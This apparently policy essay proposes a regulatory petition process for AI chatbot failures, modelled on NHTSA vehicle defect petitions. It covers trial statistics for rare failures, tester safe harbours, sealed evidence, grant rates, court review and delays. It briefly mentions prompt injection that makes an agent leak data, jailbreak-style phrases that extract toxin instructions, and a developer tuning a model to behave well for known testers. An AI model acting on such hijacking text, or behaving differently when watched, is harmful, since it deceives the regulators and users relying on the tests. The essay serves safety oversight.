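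If only one question produced dangerous doses, that might help the petitioner. Perhaps that question gave the child's weight in pounds and the others gave it in kilograms. If the petitioner changed only the unit and the dangerous doses disappeared, the petition would have something close to a mechanism. Nobody would need to know what had gone wrong inside the model, just as a driver doesn't need to know why a brake fails only in the wet.

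A petitioner could also cheat, or be careless, by trying 50 scripts and reporting only the worst, so the petition should include all the transcripts and the number of other scripts tried. The petitioner should also explain what counted as "dangerous" and who decided. Ideally, someone who didn't know the purpose of the test would mark the replies, using a standard reference for children's doses. The regulator could then rerun the script, which would take very little time for a chatbot of this kind.

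### Failures too rare for outsiders to find

If the behaviour instead occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. With 1,000 trials, that chance is about 10%, so about nine in ten petitioners who ran such a test would find nothing. A petitioner would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 1,000 trials show it | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it |
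|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 |

One example wouldn't establish the rate, either. If the behaviour occurred once in 10,000 conversations, collecting nine examples, as in the pharmacy test, would take about 90,000 conversations on average. Rare behaviour may still do a great deal of harm. If people had a million such conversations a day, about 100 would go wrong.

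An outsider may be unable to run 30,000 trials. At two minutes each, they would take one person 1,000 hours by hand, or about half a working year, and the company might change the model several times before the test was finished. Automated tests are much faster, but some services limit how many messages a person can send or forbid automation. The cost depends on the task. The whole test would cost $3,000 at an assumed ten cents per conversation, but $150,000 if each trial required an AI agent to carry out a long task at $5 per run.

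The developer is far better placed than the petitioner to show that a rare behaviour recurs, because it can run its own tests in bulk and may be able to search records of real use that no outsider can see. It would therefore be unfair to expect the petitioner to prove recurrence. A better rule would accept even a single transcript if the possible harm was grave and the petitioner gave a reason to think the result was not a freak. That reason might be a second example from another user, or a trigger that makes the behaviour more common. If a certain phrasing raised the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, a petitioner would need only 59 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

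Developers' own reward schemes can be stricter. OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme in March that pays people who find certain safety problems in its products. One category covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. OpenAI accepts these reports only if the attack works at least half the time. The pharmacy chatbot's failure rate was one-eleventh of that threshold, so an attack that succeeded at the same rate would not qualify.

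The essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls the threshold far too high, since a failure can do substantial damage even if it happens in only one scenario. That seems right for petitions. A company spending reward money has some reason to want reliable attacks, which are quicker to check and easier to fix, but a regulator deciding whether to investigate needs to consider how many people use the system and how badly a single failure could hurt them.

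### Protection for people who test models

A petitioner who runs thousands of trials may also break the developer's rules. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws. They want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that the researchers broke the published rules for testing. Farid Johnson, of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, says the 34 authors' recommendations would require developers to make that promise.

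People who look for security holes in ordinary software already have more protection. More than 350 researchers and advocates complained about the difference in an open letter in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. But CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other firms, as saying that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who gets a chatbot to quote the wrong dose hasn't broken into anything, and it is unclear whether prosecutors would count the test as security research.

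Since the 34 authors made their case, the clearest progress has been a standard promise that companies can choose to adopt. In January, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that sign up agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over work the company authorised.

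The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so the pharmacy petitioner may need protection from both the pharmacy and the developer. The promise is also voluntary. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in every new programme, but companies have to opt in to the AI version.

Anthropic's former disclosure policy shows how much the wording of a promise not to sue matters. Anthropic (2026) promised not to sue people who followed the policy in good faith, but it kept the "sole determination" of whether they had. HackerOne advises that a company should not decide this alone. The policy, which applied until Anthropic moved its reporting to another programme in May 2026, also excluded adversarial testing of Anthropic's models and problems with what the models wrote. Anthropic welcomed reports of safety problems at a separate email address,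 but its promise not to sue did not clearly cover the tests a petitioner would need to run.

Developers do let some outsiders test their models more freely. CyberScoop describes a network of testers whom OpenAI selects by application and assigns to particular projects. Some of them work as little as five to ten hours a year. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about the field's independence. Such testers may be excellent, but a company that chooses its testers also has some control over what they look for, whereas a petition process is meant for people nobody has invited.

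The law that creates AI petitions should therefore protect petitioners itself. It could bar developers from suing people or closing their accounts over tests run in good faith to support a petition. In return, testers would have to avoid other people's data, do no damage and run no more trials than they needed. Developers would object, with some reason, that they cannot tell a researcher who asks 200 times how to make a poison from someone who intends to use it. The regulator could register tests in advance and vouch for the tester if the developer suspended the account. It should not tell the developer beforehand which account will run the tests, because the developer could then make the model behave unusually well for that account.

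### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

NHTSA puts vehicle petitions online, which does little harm because learning that a drain plug can fall out doesn't make anyone more dangerous. But if a petitioner finds a phrase that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a toxin, the transcript that proves it also contains the instructions. Publishing the phrase could endanger people even if the developer fixed its model at once, because similar systems often share the same flaw, as Longpre and Appel warn.

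Few petitions would contain details too dangerous to publish. The pharmacy petitioner could publish all 200 transcripts, and parents would be safer for it. Where the details are dangerous, the petitioner could put them in a sealed annex that only the regulator, the developer and anyone else who needed to fix the flaw could read. The public part would still identify the system, describe the behaviour in general terms and give the number of trials and failures. A reader without access to the annex would know that the chatbot had given usable instructions in 9 of 200 conversations, but not how to get them. Malicious users would still learn that the flaw existed, so in extreme cases the regulator might have to withhold the model's name too.

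Some evidence is illegal even to possess. FLARE-AI checks at the start whether a report involves sexual images of children, real or generated. If it does, FLARE-AI stops the normal report and tells the reporter which authorities to contact. An AI petition form would need a similar check before accepting files.

The regulator should decide what to seal, since a developer would be tempted to call every embarrassing transcript dangerous. Companies already have considerable control over what researchers disclose. Anthropic's former policy asked researchers not to disclose a security flaw until the company gave them written notice, though Anthropic also said in the policy that it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. OpenAI requires people accepted into its reward programme for biological risks to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The law could allow researchers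 to report their findings to the regulator despite any agreement they had signed.

Sealing should also be temporary. Longpre and Appel propose a central body that would pass reports to everyone who needed them, set a delay before publication for sensitive flaws, and handle requests for more time. A petition regulator could do the same, for example by opening an annex 90 days after the developer fixed the flaw, or a year after the petition arrived if there was no fix, unless it published a reason to wait longer. Some annexes would have to stay closed for much longer. A developer can't correct every copy of a model that people have downloaded, and instructions for making a toxin remain dangerous after the chatbot that gave them is withdrawn.

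This secrecy would weaken one of the main advantages of a petition. Anyone who reads the denial of the oil pan petition can check ODI's figures, compare them with the Honda case and argue that ODI was wrong to blame the mechanics. A later petitioner can learn what evidence was missing. If the decisive transcripts are in a sealed annex, the public has to trust that the regulator read them properly and can't easily tell whether a denial was careless.

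The regulator could limit the damage by publishing as much of its reasoning as it safely can and reporting each year how many annexes it has sealed and for how long. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each annex, a short code that anyone could use to check that nobody had altered the file. These steps would not protect the files from theft. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and FLARE-AI avoids the problem by not storing reports centrally. A regulator has to keep its evidence in case someone challenges the decision, so it would need to store the annexes offline and let very few people see them. At least one of those people should be an independent reviewer who can send a denial back, because a petitioner who can't show anyone the evidence has no other way to prove the regulator wrong.

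## Granting or denying a petition

NHTSA does not have to grant a petition, even when the evidence is strong. Under section 552.8 of its regulation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), the head of the agency may also weigh "appropriate factors" such as the agency's resources, priorities and chances of winning in court.

### What NHTSA may weigh

The test used to be narrower. NHTSA granted a petition if its staff found a "reasonable possibility" that the agency would issue the requested order at the end of an investigation, and otherwise denied it. NHTSA's *Petitions for Rulemaking, Defect and Noncompliance Orders; Standards Enforcement and Defect Investigations* (1995) replaced that phrase with the three factors. NHTSA explained that the list was incomplete, that the agency need not consider every factor on it, and that no factor took priority over another. The Center for Auto Safety and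 Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted NHTSA to put safety first. The agency replied that Congress had given it broad discretion, and that a court had already rejected the Center's argument that only safety counted.

When NHTSA denied the oil pan petition, it listed two more factors: the nature of the complaint and the likelihood of finding enough evidence to establish a defect. The second factor is slightly circular, since an agency usually has to investigate to find out whether the evidence exists. It would matter even more for an AI regulator that couldn't compel developers to hand over their records.

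The chance of winning in court has affected NHTSA's decisions. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1990), a report by Congress's audit office, examined 25 investigations, covering about 37 million vehicles, in which ODI had asked for a recall and later closed the case without ordering one. NHTSA closed 21 of them because it judged the risk too small. It closed another, about General Motors cars whose rear brakes could lock, because the government had lost in a federal appeals court. It then closed three more cases about locking rear brakes because they resembled the one it had lost. These were full investigations, but NHTSA can deny a petition for the same reason before opening one.

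NHTSA also avoids certifying that a vehicle has no defect. Until 1995 its rules provided for an announcement that a defect "does not exist", although it rarely if ever made such a finding. It removed the provision so that manufacturers could not confuse the public by claiming to have received such a finding. Honda objected that people would be left in doubt about their cars. NHTSA answered that continuing an investigation until it could prove that no defect existed would take scarce resources from other work. A petition denial usually follows a lighter review than the investigations covered by that rule, so it is even weaker evidence that a product is safe.

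An AI developer would be tempted to advertise a denial as proof that its system is safe. The regulator could print a standard warning against that reading at the top of each denial, but stating the deciding reason would help more. A petitioner whose evidence fell short can run more trials. If the regulator accepted the evidence but had no staff to pursue it, more trials would not help, and the petitioner would do better to complain to whoever sets the regulator's budget.

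### How many petitions NHTSA grants

Nobody appears to have published an overall grant rate. Searching the Federal Register would give a misleading estimate, because NHTSA has to publish a notice there only when it denies a petition. A reader who found the denials of the petitions about Teslas, Kias, oil pans and trailers might conclude that NHTSA never grants any.

The best research data set covers investigations of all kinds. For *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, Damavandi and Astvansh gathered the documents that NHTSA publishes when it opens and closes a case. They looked for documents on 690 investigations that NHTSA had opened or closed between January 2009 and May 2021, and found them for 650. The documents cover 628 openings and 577 closings, involving 187 manufacturers.

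The paper's sample includes petitions, because NHTSA counts a defect petition as a type of investigation, as NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* explains. The paper does not report how many petitions NHTSA granted, but it does chart the investigations opened by type. Of these, 354 were preliminary evaluations and 89 were engineering analyses, which leaves 185 for petitions and the various queries into recalls and equipment. The sample therefore includes at most 185 petitions, or about 15 a year, and probably many fewer.

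The paper reports that 309 of the 577 closed investigations, or about 54%, led to at least one recall. This is not a success rate for petitions, because most of those cases were not petitions, and some were recall queries, which are opened only after a manufacturer has announced a recall.

Other counts cover more petitions but omit the outcomes. AI Analytics' *NHTSA ODI investigations (5,334 pre-recall safety probes)* finds 502 defect petitions in a publicly downloadable NHTSA file. NHTSA's online list has only 4,194 investigations of all types, so even the total depends on the source. Four of the ten newest entries on that list in November 2026 were petitions, all still undecided.

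RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a copy of the agency's list, includes seven petitions from April 2018 to September 2019. Three of them appear to have been granted, because ODI later opened a preliminary evaluation on the same subject: fires in the Hyundai Santa Fe Sport, bad welds in the frame of the Jeep Wrangler, and Nissan Rogues that braked for no reason. The list doesn't record these as grants, so three in seven is only a rough estimate for one short period.

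ODI granted three of the seven petitions (43%). Two of the other four arrived in the last five weeks of the period, so ODI may have granted them later. If the seven were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval would be very wide, from about 16% to 75%.

Petitioners appear to have fared worse in 2025, the most recent complete year. NHTSA denied both petitions known to have 2025 numbers, DP25-001 and DP25-002.

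| Sample | Petitions | Grants | Denials | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Analytics, all years in the download file | 502 | Not counted | Not counted | No outcomes |
| Damavandi and Astvansh, January 2009 to May 2021 | At most 185 opened | Not counted | Not counted | The 185 includes recall and equipment queries |
| RecallCheck, April 2018 to September 2019 | 7 | 3, inferred | Unknown | Later grants would not appear |
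| Petitions known to have 2025 numbers | 2 | 0 | 2 | Very small sample |
| Four newest petitions in November 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0 | All undecided |

None of these sources counts withdrawals, so petitioners may have dropped some of the petitions that look like denials. Figures for recent years also take a long time to become final. For example, ODI opened petition DP23001 in April 2023 and closed it in March 2026, according to NHTSA's *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026).

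The uncertainty about the grant rate matters for staffing an AI regulator. If the regulator received 50 petitions a year, it would open five investigations at a grant rate of one in ten and about 21 at a rate of three in seven. ODI also opened an average of 21 preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses a year from 2018 to 2021, according to the inspector general's figures.

### Reasons the rate might be low

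If NHTSA has granted few petitions since 2020, the petitions may have been weak, the agency may have been too strict, or manufacturers may have dealt with the problems before the agency decided.

NHTSA has blamed the petitions, telling the Associated Press in 2014 that most "do not provide sufficient data for NHTSA to evaluate the issues raised" unless it does more work itself, as The Durango Herald reported. The petitions about oil pans and trailers fit that description. But even a careful petitioner can lack data, because a manufacturer usually has far more of it than its customers and only NHTSA can make the manufacturer answer questions.

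The amount of evidence ODI wants before it opens an investigation on its own initiative helps show whether NHTSA is too strict. In Damavandi and Astvansh's data, NHTSA had an average of 33 complaints when it opened a preliminary evaluation, but the number varied widely. In November 2026 NHTSA opened one after only five reports that a magnetic clip on a child's car seat had broken into small pieces. A child had put at least one of the pieces in their mouth. The same month it opened another after eight complaints from owners and four reports from the manufacturer about burns from Ford airbags. A petitioner with a dozen well-documented injuries might reasonably expect the same treatment.

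In November 2009, the Center for Auto Safety petitioned NHTSA about fires in Jeeps with the fuel tank behind the rear axle. It had reports of 12 fires, nine injuries and one death. NHTSA granted the petition, and by the time Chrysler agreed to a recall in June 2013, the investigation had found 51 deaths in fires. Chrysler maintained that the Jeeps were no worse than comparable vehicles, but it agreed to fit trailer hitches to protect the tanks in low-speed crashes. The case shows that a petition can lead to the discovery of much more harm than the petitioner knew about, which is a reason not to set the standard for granting petitions too high.

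Manufacturers do act while ODI is investigating them. In 290 of the 577 closed investigations, the recall came before ODI closed the file. There is no comparable figure for petitions, and manufacturers sometimes do much less than issue a recall. When a consumer group in North Carolina petitioned about coolant leaking into the transmissions of Nissan trucks, Nissan said the leaks were not a safety problem and pointed to its extended warranty, which covered the transmission for 10 years or 100,000 miles. The warranty would save an owner a large repair bill, but only after the transmission had failed, possibly on a motorway.

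Better records would help separate these explanations. For each petition, a researcher would need the number and severity of the incidents known at the time, the reason for any denial, and what the manufacturer did between the petition and the decision. The researcher would also need to follow the denied models for several years. If the petitions were weak, few of those models should later have recalls or many more injuries, whereas a fair number should if NHTSA was too strict. If manufacturers acted first, repairs should cluster in the months before the denial and complaints should fall after it.

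It would also be useful to compare investigations that began with a petition with those that ODI started itself. Suppose 80% of the petitioned investigations ended in a recall, but only 50% of ODI's own did. That would suggest that ODI demands stronger evidence from petitioners than from its own staff, and turns away borderline cases that it would have pursued if its staff had raised them. The test is rough, because a few petitions with overwhelming evidence could raise the recall rate even if ODI treated borderline cases the same way whoever raised them.

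Much of this material is public. NHTSA was still updating its downloadable file in November 2026, according to NHTSA's *Investigations Data* (2024). But someone would have to read several hundred closing documents to classify the outcomes. An AI regulator could avoid this by recording each outcome and the reason for it in a searchable form from the first petition.

### The Tesla door releases

NHTSA denied Kevin Clouse's petition about Tesla's emergency door releases, DP25-002, partly because no rule covered the problem. In a letter dated 7 November 2025, Clouse argued that the hidden release in the 2022 Model 3 violated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 206. NHTSA concluded that further investigation was unlikely to find a defect and that the issue was "best addressed through the rulemaking process". It published the denial on 24 July 2026 (NHTSA, 2026).

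Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules* (2026) gives more of the agency's reasoning. Standard 206 covers locks, latches and hinges, and is meant to keep doors from opening in a crash and people from being thrown out. It has no requirements for where a manual release should be or how to label it. NHTSA also searched for similar complaints about the 179,031 cars and found one, about Clouse's own car. That car had lost power in a frontal crash, and its electric door mechanism had stopped working. The agency noted that an illustrated section on emergencies in the owner's manual shows where to find the release.

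Three days before Clouse wrote his letter, NHTSA's rulemaking office received a separate petition for a new standard requiring "a robust and obvious door egress system in all motor vehicles". NHTSA granted that petition in the same decision and acknowledged that a hidden release could trap people after a crash or fire.

The two outcomes are legally consistent. If no standard covers the release, Tesla cannot have violated one. But a car can meet every standard and still have a defect, so the gap in Standard 206 settles only half of Clouse's case. On whether the release is defective, NHTSA relied on the owner's manual and the lack of complaints, and neither is very convincing. Someone in a car filling with smoke is unlikely to look for the manual's illustrated section. Complaints may be rare because most owners will never need to get out quickly after the power has failed, and some of those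 who do will not survive to report it. Members of Congress cited 15 deaths connected with door handles when they introduced a bill on the subject in January 2026.

Clouse named a single model year, which didn't help because it limited the search for complaints. NHTSA was already investigating the door handles of the Tesla Model Y after parents reported that children had been trapped in the back. Electrek reports that the agency opened another investigation in December 2025, into the Model 3's door releases, but that seems to be the file for Clouse's petition.

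A new standard may eventually do more good than a recall of one model, since it would bind every manufacturer. But it will probably take years and would apply only to future cars. Granting a petition for a rule also doesn't guarantee that NHTSA will issue one. For now, owners of the 2022 Model 3 have no recall, and NHTSA has not issued a new rule.

In the other 2025 petition, DP25-001, Luis Armando Vega asked NHTSA to investigate plastic shields that he said deteriorated and came off the underside of 2020 Ford Explorers. The agency decided that the issues "do not warrant a defect investigation at this time", according to the summary of its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP25-001*. The petition raised only the ordinary question of whether a part on one model failed often enough, and dangerously enough, to justify an investigation, so a new standard for the whole industry would have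 been an odd response.

Most AI petitions would be closer to Clouse's than to Vega's. Few binding standards specify how a chatbot must behave, so a regulator that could deny petitions for lack of a standard could deny nearly all of them. The law should prohibit denial on that ground. The regulator would then have to decide whether the behaviour creates an unreasonable risk, even if no rule forbids it.

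Sometimes a rule would still be the better answer. If only the pharmacy's chatbot quotes adult doses to the parents of small children, the regulator should investigate the pharmacy and its developer. If nearly every chatbot does so when a parent gives the child's weight in pounds, a rule on medical doses would be fairer and more effective than a dozen investigations. The regulator could also investigate the most dangerous product while it drafts the rule.

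Clouse was lucky that somebody else had asked for a new standard that same week. Otherwise NHTSA could have told him that the problem was best left to rulemaking and then not started any rulemaking. An AI regulator that denies a petition on this ground should have to treat the petition as a request for a rule and answer that request too.

### Whether a court can review a denial

A petitioner who is denied can try again with better evidence, as the Institute for Safer Trucking did. Suing the regulator is much harder. The Center for Auto Safety sued after NHTSA denied the petition about Ford transmissions, and it won at first but later lost.

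The main obstacle was *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court ruling. It requires courts to presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because such decisions depend on resources and priorities that judges are badly placed to assess. The presumption does not hold if the statute contains a standard that a court can apply.

In 1987, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel held that the "reasonable possibility" test, which NHTSA's regulation still contained, gave courts a standard for checking whether the evidence supported the agency's answer. They stressed that this check would be modest. A court could read the agency's file as well as its published reasons, but it could not consider new evidence or decide which side had the better case, and it would have to uphold the denial if the file contained enough to support it. Judge Robert Bork dissented.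 He believed that Congress had meant to exclude review altogether, but he rested his dissent on the narrower point that a court should read only the agency's statement of reasons.

After Bork left the court and another judge replaced him, the panel reheard the case. In the D.C. Circuit's *Center for Auto Safety v. Elizabeth H. Dole, Secretary, Department of Transportation* (1988), the majority concluded that the regulation let NHTSA consider its resources, its priorities and its chances in court alongside safety. Because the regulation didn't specify how much weight to give each factor, a judge could not tell whether the agency had weighed them wrongly.

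Chief Judge Patricia Wald, who had written the 1987 opinion, dissented. Wald pointed out that NHTSA's published denials had always relied on safety and on whether a remedy was feasible. In the Ford case, the agency had cited a lack of new engineering evidence and had not mentioned resources. Wald thought the court should treat NHTSA's stated reason as its real one and review it.

This seems the better argument on the facts of the case, but it has had little chance of success since 1995, because NHTSA's new wording removed the "reasonable possibility" test it depended on. Some narrow exceptions to *Heckler v. Chaney* remain, though an ordinary disagreement about transmissions or door releases doesn't meet any of them. According to GAO, a court may still step in if an agency wrongly believes it has no power to act, if its policy is so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties, or if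 it violates constitutional rights.

The Center also asked Congress to change the law. In 1989 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have let courts review denials of petitions, but the Senate removed that clause before passing the rest. Officials at the Department of Transportation had opposed the clause because they feared many lawsuits, which would take engineers and lawyers away from the defects the department had chosen to investigate.

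The Center's director replied that the difficulty of proving a decision "arbitrary and capricious", the usual test in such cases, would discourage most people from suing. The record supported this, since only the Center itself had challenged a denial in court from 1974 until the Senate committee reported in 1989. The director added that the real value of court review was that it made NHTSA consider possible public opposition before refusing to investigate. If so, the number of lawsuits would be a poor measure of the benefit.

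### The fresh hearing for chemicals

Congress gave people who petition about chemicals much stronger rights. Under section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, anyone may petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate a chemical. The EPA has 90 days to grant or deny the petition. If it denies the petition or misses the deadline, the petitioner has 60 days to sue.

When the petition asks for a new rule, the court holds a fresh hearing and does not defer to the EPA's view of the evidence. The petitioner has to show that the chemical more likely than not presents an unreasonable risk. If the petitioner succeeds, the court orders the EPA to start the regulatory process. Congress had refused roughly the same right to vehicle petitioners two years earlier. The D.C. Circuit describes the clause that would have granted it, which a House committee struck from the vehicle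 bill.

The best-known use of section 21 is a petition to ban adding fluoride to drinking water. The campaign group Food & Water Watch and others filed it with the EPA in November 2016, citing studies that linked fluoride to lower intelligence in children. The EPA denied the petition in February 2017, and the petitioners sued. The EPA asked the court to consider only the evidence in the original petition, but Judge Edward Chen refused, which allowed both sides to rely on research that appeared during the case.

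After trials in 2020 and 2024, Chen ruled in September 2024 that fluoride at the level normally used in American water posed an unreasonable risk to children's intelligence. Chen said this was not a finding that fluoridated water certainly causes harm. The order left the EPA free to choose its response, anything from a warning to a ban. The EPA appealed in January 2025.

The case supports both sides of the argument about court review. The EPA denied the petition within three months, and a judge who heard the experts at length reached the opposite conclusion. But the ruling came almost eight years after the petition. A single judge also had to settle a scientific dispute on which public health bodies had long held firm views, and the ruling required the EPA to address fluoride even if the agency thought other chemicals were more dangerous.

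### Court review of AI petitions

An AI petition system could offer some review of a denial without a fresh hearing. Suppose the regulator denies the petition about the pharmacy's chatbot and writes that all nine dangerous replies came from one badly worded question.

| Type of review | What the court examines | What it could do about this denial |
|---|---|---|
| None, as for NHTSA today | Nothing | Leave it in place |
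| Reasons only, as Bork preferred | The published explanation | Overturn it only if the explanation makes no sense |
| Review of the file, as the 1987 ruling allowed | The explanation and the evidence the regulator had | Check the transcripts to see whether one question really produced all nine replies |
| Fresh hearing, as for chemicals | Old and new evidence | Hear experts, consider 2,000 new conversations and decide whether the risk is unreasonable |

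Review of the file would suit AI best. It would catch a regulator that had misread or ignored the transcripts, and it would matter most where the evidence is in a sealed annex, which the public can't check but judges can read in private. A fresh hearing would be too slow for most AI petitions, since the developer might replace the model several times before the trial. It would also encourage petitioners to save their best evidence for the judge.

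Even limited review has drawbacks. Officials who expect to defend every denial in court will write longer denials and may take more time over them. A developer with a large legal budget might demand the same right to challenge grants, which could delay urgent investigations. The regulator might also protect itself by making its own rules vaguer. NHTSA had already won the Ford case when it dropped the "reasonable possibility" test, but it said it made the change to remove any doubt about its discretion. Congress could prevent this by putting the test for AI petitions in the statute, where the regulator could not rewrite it.

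Limited resources pose the hardest problem. No court should order a small agency to investigate everything, so the law would have to let the regulator deny some sound petitions for lack of staff. But if judges could review a denial only when it was based on the evidence, the regulator would have a strong reason to cite a lack of staff in every denial.

Under the chemicals law, a court that finds an unreasonable risk may still let the EPA postpone action if the agency is dealing with greater risks and lacks the resources to do more. A law could likewise require an AI regulator to postpone, rather than deny, sound petitions it lacks the resources to pursue, to publish a list of them, and to say which investigations it put ahead of them. Petitioners could then see whether the regulator was really short of staff, and legislators could see which investigations a larger budget would fund.

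Many disputes don't have to go to court. The independent reviewer who checks sealed evidence could also check other denials if the petitioner asked within 30 days and pointed to a specific mistake. In the pharmacy case, the reviewer would only have to check whether the same question appeared in all nine transcripts.

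## How long decisions and investigations take

A petitioner can't ask anyone to review a denial until NHTSA issues it, and NHTSA often decides late. On 4 December 2026 it denied a petition about Tesla's electronics that it had been considering for almost three and a half years.

The 120-day limit covers only the decision on a petition. The time from petition to recall, which matters most to drivers, has no limit. If ODI met the 120-day limit and its own targets for a preliminary evaluation and an engineering analysis, a petition would take 605 days, or about 20 months, to go through every stage.

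NHTSA's dates can be misleading because ODI counts a petition as open from the day it creates a file, which can be months after the petition arrives. The agency may also publish its reasons for a denial in the Federal Register long after it made the decision.

### Two outside checks

In 2014 the Associated Press reviewed all 15 petitions that drivers had filed since 2010. NHTSA had missed the 120-day deadline for 12 of them, according to the AP story in Claims Journal. In eight cases it had taken more than a year to open an investigation or close the file. The agency faces no penalty for missing the deadline, though it had fined General Motors and Toyota millions of dollars for disclosing safety problems late.

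The petition about coolant leaks in Nissan trucks had been pending since February 2012. The consumer group that filed it had since received 500 to 600 similar complaints, though its director knew of no injuries.

Nine years after the Associated Press review, the inspector general's audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, found that little had improved. ODI took 331 days to grant one petition, which appears from the audit's case summaries to have concerned bad frame welds in Jeep Wranglers. It took 695 days to deny another, apparently about rust that could cause fuel tanks to come loose from old Isuzus and Hondas. The table gives the averages.

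| Type of case | Limit or target (days) | Average days open, 2018–2019 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | 120 | 339 | 175 (one petition) |
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 | 617 | 296 (six cases) |
| Engineering analysis | 365 | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Recall query | 120 | 488 | None sampled |

The samples were small. For 2018 and 2019, the auditors drew 27 of 69 cases at random, and 26 missed their targets. For 2021, they chose eight of 31, and seven missed. The case summaries for the earlier period list only three petitions, so one slow petition could have greatly raised the 339-day average.

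Eleven of the 27 cases and four of the eight were still open when the auditors did their analysis. This almost certainly makes the averages too low, because the auditors either counted open cases only up to that day, which understates how long they lasted, or left them out, which probably excluded the slowest cases.

The same problem makes 2021 look better than it was. A preliminary evaluation that ODI opened in January 2021 could have been open for at most about 800 days when the audit ended in March 2023. The fall from 617 days to 296 may therefore reflect both real progress and the shorter period over which the auditors could observe the 2021 cases.

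The inspector general recommended a system to make sure petitioners got an answer within 120 days. NHTSA agreed and expected to have new procedures in place by the end of July 2023.

### Decisions since the audit

NHTSA's record since the audit came out is poor. The table shows six petitions it has decided in that time. Three of them concern Tesla, which attracts unusual attention, so they may not be typical.

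| Petition | Filed or received | Decided | Days to decide | Reasons published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kia and Hyundai throttles (DP21-003) | 10 October 2021 | 20 June 2023 | 618 | 18 June 2026 |
| Hyundai and Kia oil pans (DP22-003) | 13 June 2022 | 13 December 2023 | 548 | 2024 |
| Tesla pedals (DP23-001) | 21 March 2023 | 18 March 2026 | 1,093 | 30 March 2026 |
| Tesla electronics (DP23-002) | By 29 June 2023 | 4 December 2026 | At least 1,254 | Due by 18 January 2027 |
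| Kia engines (DP24-002) | 15 February 2024 | By 17 July 2024 | At most 153 | 17 July 2024 |
| Tesla door releases (DP25-002) | 24 November 2025 | 22 July 2026 | 240 | 24 July 2026 |

NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP21-003* records that Tom Murray and Byron Bloch filed the throttle petition in October 2021 and widened it in August 2022. The agency denied the petition in a two-page record dated 20 June 2023, in which it promised to publish a notice later (NHTSA, 2023). The notice, with the agency's full reasons, came out in June 2026. PolicyRisk gives both dates. This timeline is the easiest to misread, because a reader who sees only the notice could conclude that the decision took more than four and a half years. The agency took 618 days to decide and another 1,094 days to publish the notice, although the law allowed 45 days for publication.

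ODI did real work during the 618 days. The petitioners sent it 1,119 reports, 220 of them about crashes. ODI found that technicians, engineers or outside experts had inspected 69 of the crashed vehicles without finding a defect in the throttle control. It also had usable crash recordings from 13 vehicles, and 11 of the recordings pointed to a driver pressing the wrong pedal. It is much harder to explain why the notice took another three years. The auditors had found that ODI published its denials on time in the cases they sampled, so this delay may be unusual.

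Costas Lakafossis's petition about Tesla's pedals had far less evidence behind it. NHTSA (2026) lists a single complaint, and ODI found only a handful of collisions that might fit his theory. Data from those cars showed that they had responded properly to their drivers. The agency still took 1,093 days to decide. A quick denial would have been better for everyone, including Tesla, which spent three years with an undecided petition about roughly 2.3 million of its cars.

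The petition about Tesla's electronics asked NHTSA to reconsider its denial of Brian Sparks's claims. According to NHTSA (2023), the petitioner theorized that sudden heavy demands on the cars' 12-volt electrical systems might have caused some of the crashes. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency found no basis for linking that theory to the incidents and thought driver error was the likely cause. Some of the delay arose because the petitioner kept sending material until mid-2025, but NHTSA took well over a year after that to decide.

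Petitioners often add evidence late, as Sparks, Murray and Bloch all did. An AI regulator could decide the original petition on time and treat any addition that substantially widens it as a new petition with its own deadline. Otherwise, a conscientious petitioner who keeps testing a model could delay the decision indefinitely.

NHTSA can act on a petition quickly. Elizabeth Margulies wrote to the agency in February 2024 about Kia engines that lost power, and NHTSA published its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP24-002* (2024) 153 days later, within the 165 days the law allows for the decision and the notice together.

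### Time lost before a file opens

For some petitions, much of the 120 days passes before ODI opens a file. The dates below come from NHTSA's online list and, for the Robotaxis, from NHTSA (2026).

| Petition | Received in 2026 | File opened | Days before opening | Days left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Robotaxis in school zones | 23 September | 9 October | 16 | 104 |
| Hyundai Palisade windscreens that fog up | 17 September | 16 November | 60 | 60 |
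| Landing gear on Great Dane trailers | 28 July | 23 October | 87 | 33 |
| Intoxalock breathalysers | 11 August (date on petition) | 19 November | 100 | 20 |
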